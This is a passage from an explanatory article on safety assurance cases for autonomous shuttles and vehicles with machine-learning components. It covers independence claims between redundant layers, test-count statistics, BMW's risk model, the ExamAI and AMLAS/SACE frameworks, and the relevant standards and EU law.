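| The three layers fail independently | Separate sensors, separate training data, a review of shared parts | No overlooked condition affects several layers |
| The shuttle stops driving outside its ODD | Tests of the visibility sensor and the position check | The sensors recognise every excluded condition |

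Engineers need 630 test demands in total to support the claims about the three individual layers. They would need about 300,000 to show directly that all three layers fail together on at most one demand in 100,000. They avoid nearly all of those tests by claiming that the layers fail independently, although the evidence for that claim is mostly diagrams and design decisions.

This makes it the weakest claim in the table, and also the one that increases collisions the most if it is wrong. Collisions double if the planner fails twice as often as claimed, but rise 100-fold if the checker misses every pedestrian that the planner misses. In the fog example, collisions rose 27-fold even though each layer's own claim still held.

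*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why a checklist is a poor substitute for an assurance case. An auditor can confirm that a manufacturer did every analysis a standard requires, but the reasons those analyses make the product safe remain unstated. Those reasons may depend on an assumption that no longer holds, such as that safety functions are simple.

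Suppliers can write their own parts of the safety case. In one example, an infrared camera reports whether a worker is in a certain area. The supplier's claim holds only if the camera can detect body heat through the worker's clothes. The manufacturer cannot guarantee this with another component, so the warehouse operator may have to restrict what workers wear.

### Thirty thousand demands or 300 million

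The numbers of tests in the table follow from a simple rule. If a layer's PFD is p, it passes n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then fix the software, they have to restart the count, preferably with new test data, because they have used the old data to improve the layer.

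Suppose two layers together may fail on at most one demand in 100 million. Testing the pair directly takes about 300 million demands without a joint failure. If the layers are independent, engineers can instead show that each has a PFD of at most 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 failure-free demands per layer. Being 95% confident of both bounds at once takes about 37,000 per layer, which is still about 4,000 times fewer demands in total. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each meeting ten demands a year, would meet 30,000 demands in three years and 300 million in 30,000 years.

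It is easy to see why developers like this argument. Mobileye used it to reduce the driving needed to validate its perception to about 100,000 hours, and BMW used it to explain its voting channels. But the whole saving comes from the independence claim. If the two layers' failures have a correlation of only 0.01, the probability that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.0001 + 0.0001² ≈ 0.000001

This is 100 times the permitted value. The separate tests would not reveal it, because each layer still meets its own target. Testing both layers on the same 30,000 demands would hardly help, since the chance of seeing even one joint failure would be only about 3%.

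Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much evidence a low correlation requires. If the true correlation is zero, the number of joint tests needed to show that it is small enough is roughly:

n ≈ 2.7 / (permitted probability that both layers fail)

For the two layers, this is 270 million demands, almost as many as the direct test needs. Redundancy may still make the shuttle much safer, but statistics alone cannot prove it with less testing. The rest of the evidence has to come from knowing how the layers work and what could make them fail together.

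The direct test is hardly an option for road vehicles. Even in the group's most favourable case, labelling the images would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. This estimate relies on the group's working assumption that images taken ten metres apart are independent. If they are not, the test would require even more images.

### BMW's model of what the channels share

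In the safety framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, Werling and colleagues model how road conditions affect each channel and calculate the risk of injury from that model, rather than only multiplying failure rates. They require a positive risk balance, which means that injuries of each severity must be rarer with the system on than with human drivers, by a chosen safety factor. They count only crashes that the system causes, and leave out those that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

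The engineers have three options for each hazard. They can accept it, as in their example of a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, which would cause less than one severe injury in a billion hours. They can remove a feature, such as automatic lane changes, if the sensors seem unable to make it safe enough. Otherwise they set a safety requirement and design the system to meet it.

The stationary car that blocks part of the lane needs such a requirement. The engineers look for conditions that change how far away each sensor detects the car, and they vary several conditions together. In an illustration with simulated data, 100 trials that changed one condition at a time showed no effect from the car's angle, because they varied the angle only at low speed, where it had no effect. A set of 96 trials covering all 16 combinations of four conditions did show an effect.

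A condition that affects several channels belongs in the model even if its effect on each is weak, because it can make them fail together. Rain also belongs in the model because it affects both detection and braking. The engineers enter these influences in a Bayesian network and draw many random encounters from it, each with its own speed, sensor errors and braking.

The first result for the blocked lane, from 100,000 simulated encounters, was a 0.0056% probability of a severe or fatal injury per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, this amounts to about 1,100 such injuries in a billion hours. That is far more than the example's figure of 150 for human drivers, even though the human figure covers all kinds of accidents in traffic jams.

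The formula for independent channels does not capture this. With the same test results, it gives a 0.0011% probability that the vote misses the car completely, a fifth of the simulated probability of severe injury. The simulation also includes late detections. At higher speeds, all three sensors detected the stationary car later and the braking distance was longer. The engineers responded by limiting how much faster the BMW may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because stationary cars typically come from a queue in that lane.

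BMW's engineers simplified the numbers, so the example shows how the method works but not how safe the real car is. The model can also include only the shared causes that someone has thought of. For complete misses, the framework still allows engineers to assume independence if the channels use different kinds of sensor and separate training data. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that failures are too rare for a good estimate of how strongly they depend on each other. Gottschalk's group found that training networks on separate data left most of the correlation in place, although the networks did not use different kinds of sensor.

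The calculation leaves out programming errors, because there is no generally accepted method for estimating their probability. BMW relies on the development methods of ISO 26262 to keep them rare. The framework supported the car's regulatory approval, so at least one authority has accepted this kind of argument for motorway traffic jams. A shuttle in a town would need the same analysis for far more scenarios.

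### The two lines of argument from ExamAI

ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, looked for a way to argue that a learned component is safe enough. Safety standards usually give a function a safety integrity level and list suitable development methods for each level. Adler and Klaes see two obstacles to extending these lists to machine learning. First, nobody has measured how effective the existing methods are for ordinary software, so there is no benchmark for new ones. Second, learned models cannot meet the targets. At the strictest level, a function may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, whereas learned models for common classification tasks get between one case in 1,000 and one in ten wrong.

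The project therefore proposed two claims for each learned component. The first is that developers have reduced the probability of dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable. Before arguing this for the shuttle's pedestrian detector, they have to explain why conventional software could not do the job and show that the architecture limits the harm from a missed pedestrian. They then have to show that they chose the most effective measures and that further measures would cost too much for what they achieve.

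The second claim is that the remaining failure probability meets a numerical target. The evidence for this claim comes from tests and operation, and the engineers also have to defend the quality of the test data.

Either claim could be true without the other. A detector might meet its target even though a cheap additional sensor would halve its remaining misses. Another detector might be the best anyone can build and still miss too many people to be used on a public road.

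Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, extend the second claim. They want the calculation to include the quality of the test data and the chance that the component is working outside its intended scope. The effect can be large. If one demand in 1,000 occurs in conditions the tests did not cover, and the engineers assume the detector fails on all of them, they cannot claim a PFD below 0.001, even if the detector has passed a million tests.

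Both ExamAI claims are about a single learned component. The shuttle's developers would still need the independence claim to combine the detector with the other layers.

### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York has published step-by-step guidance for writing such arguments. AMLAS, which SMIRK's developers used, covers one learned component in six stages: its role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the complete system.

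McDermid and colleagues describe SACE's eight phases. Engineers define the surroundings where the system will operate and identify hazardous scenarios. They write a safe operating concept describing how the system should stay safe in normal situations, in difficult ones such as a sudden rainstorm, and after a failure. They derive safety requirements from this concept, then justify the design, analyse possible failures, plan for situations outside the intended conditions and verify the result. Each phase has a template for its part of the argument, which the engineers fill in with their findings.

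Two further analyses connect SACE with AMLAS. One looks for errors in the world model that could lead to dangerous decisions, and the other looks for decisions that would be dangerous even with a perfect world model. For the shuttle, the first analysis should reveal that the planner and the checker read the same object list.

The claim that the layers fail independently has to be part of the SACE argument, because AMLAS covers one component at a time. Two detectors could each have a sound AMLAS argument and still both miss the same pedestrian in fog.

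Adler and Kläs point out in their KAN article that AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. The ExamAI claims could fill this gap, and in 2022 they were examining whether the structure of these claims could serve as a version of AMLAS. The LOPAAS project set out to combine the approaches.

### When auditors disagree

An assurance case is useful only if someone can judge it. ExamAI discussed its proposal with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, and Adler and Klaes report several objections. Two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same argument. People who understand both safety engineering and data science are extremely rare. Suppliers may want to hide the inner part of their argument to protect trade secrets, but then others cannot check it for mistakes. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper than an assurance case.

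The objection about trade secrets is particularly serious for layered protection. To judge whether a camera and a radar from different suppliers fail independently, an auditor has to compare how each was trained and tested, which neither supplier can do alone.

Some researchers are developing techniques to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on these techniques in decisions about critical systems. Research has continued, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes revising the confidence while the system is in use.

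Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. In a common version, r observations that support a claim and s that contradict it give:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Thirty successful brake tests then give a belief of 94% that the brake works on a given demand, and an uncertainty of 6%. After 300 successful tests, the uncertainty is below 1%. This clearly shows how much evidence supports a number. It helps less with the independence claim, because a review of shared parts does not produce countable observations. An expert has to choose the values, so the result depends on the quality of the expert's judgement.

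### After the shuttle enters service

Developers can test some assumptions in an assurance case only on the road. They can give each part of the argument a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement that shows whether a claim or assumption still holds. Adler and Klaes also expect indicators to reveal situations that nobody had considered. For Waymo's fleet, one indicator could have been the time remote staff took to answer a request, which rose sharply during the San Francisco blackout.

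The operator can also use an indicator to test the shuttle's independence claim. If the planner and the checker are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles meets 10,000 demands a year, so it should need the emergency brake about once a year. If it needs the brake five times in a year, the claim is probably wrong, because the chance of five or more would be only 0.4% if the claim were true. In the fog example the fleet would need the brake 27 times a year, so the operator could notice the problem within months, and in most cases before anyone was hurt.

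However, the brake in the earlier example also stopped the fleet for false alarms about 131,000 times a year. Someone has to separate the few necessary stops from these false alarms, probably with software that can itself miss a pedestrian. The indicator is also better at warning that the claimed rate is too low than at confirming it, because even if the true rate is twice as high as claimed, there is about a 14% chance of a year without a necessary stop.

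A BMW team analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock. If incidents cluster on a stretch of road, the company can switch the system off there. Werling and colleagues note that traffic may change over time, possibly because of automated vehicles themselves. They say the Personal Pilot L3 is performing within expectations, but they give no figures, so outsiders cannot compare the predicted risk with the actual risk.

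Engineers also have to revisit the safety argument when they update the software. BMW records the raw sensor data from its track tests so that engineers can run new software on the same encounters. This works well for a detector but less well for a planner, because a new planner may drive differently and would then have received different images. A new planner also changes the situations that the checker and the brake have to handle, so the engineers have to re-examine the claims about both.

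### What standards and law require

ISO 26262 has the most specific rule about independence. Developers may meet a strict requirement with two lower-grade components, such as two of grade B in place of one of grade D, but only if the components are sufficiently independent and each meets the original requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues point out that a perception channel fails the second condition, because every camera, radar or lidar channel occasionally misses something. BMW therefore had to develop each of its channels to the full grade, even though the system combines them by vote. Developers get no credit under the standard for combining imperfect channels, although they get a great deal under the statistical argument.

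ISO 21448 deals with imperfect perception. For vehicles that drive without constant supervision, it suggests translating an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument. According to BMW's engineers, it assumes that the component targets already exist. A developer can therefore follow both documents and still have to work out how the layers' failures combine.

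ISO/TS 5083 followed in 2025 and gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes how to use AI in safety functions. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, can set requirements because it is a technical specification rather than a technical report. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is based on a safety case with performance indicators.

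European law regulates who checks a safety function more than how the layers combine. *AI at work* (2021) describes the original proposal for the Machinery Regulation, under which manufacturers could no longer approve AI-based safety functions themselves but needed a notified body (an officially recognised testing organisation) to do so. The final regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, keeps this rule for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This wording leaves room for dispute over whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before the machine is sold.

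The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible means, but sets no test for whether a backup is independent. Lawmakers have postponed the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Both laws matter more for warehouse robots than for the shuttle, because the EU regulates road vehicles mainly through type approval. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which applied to BMW's system, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service.
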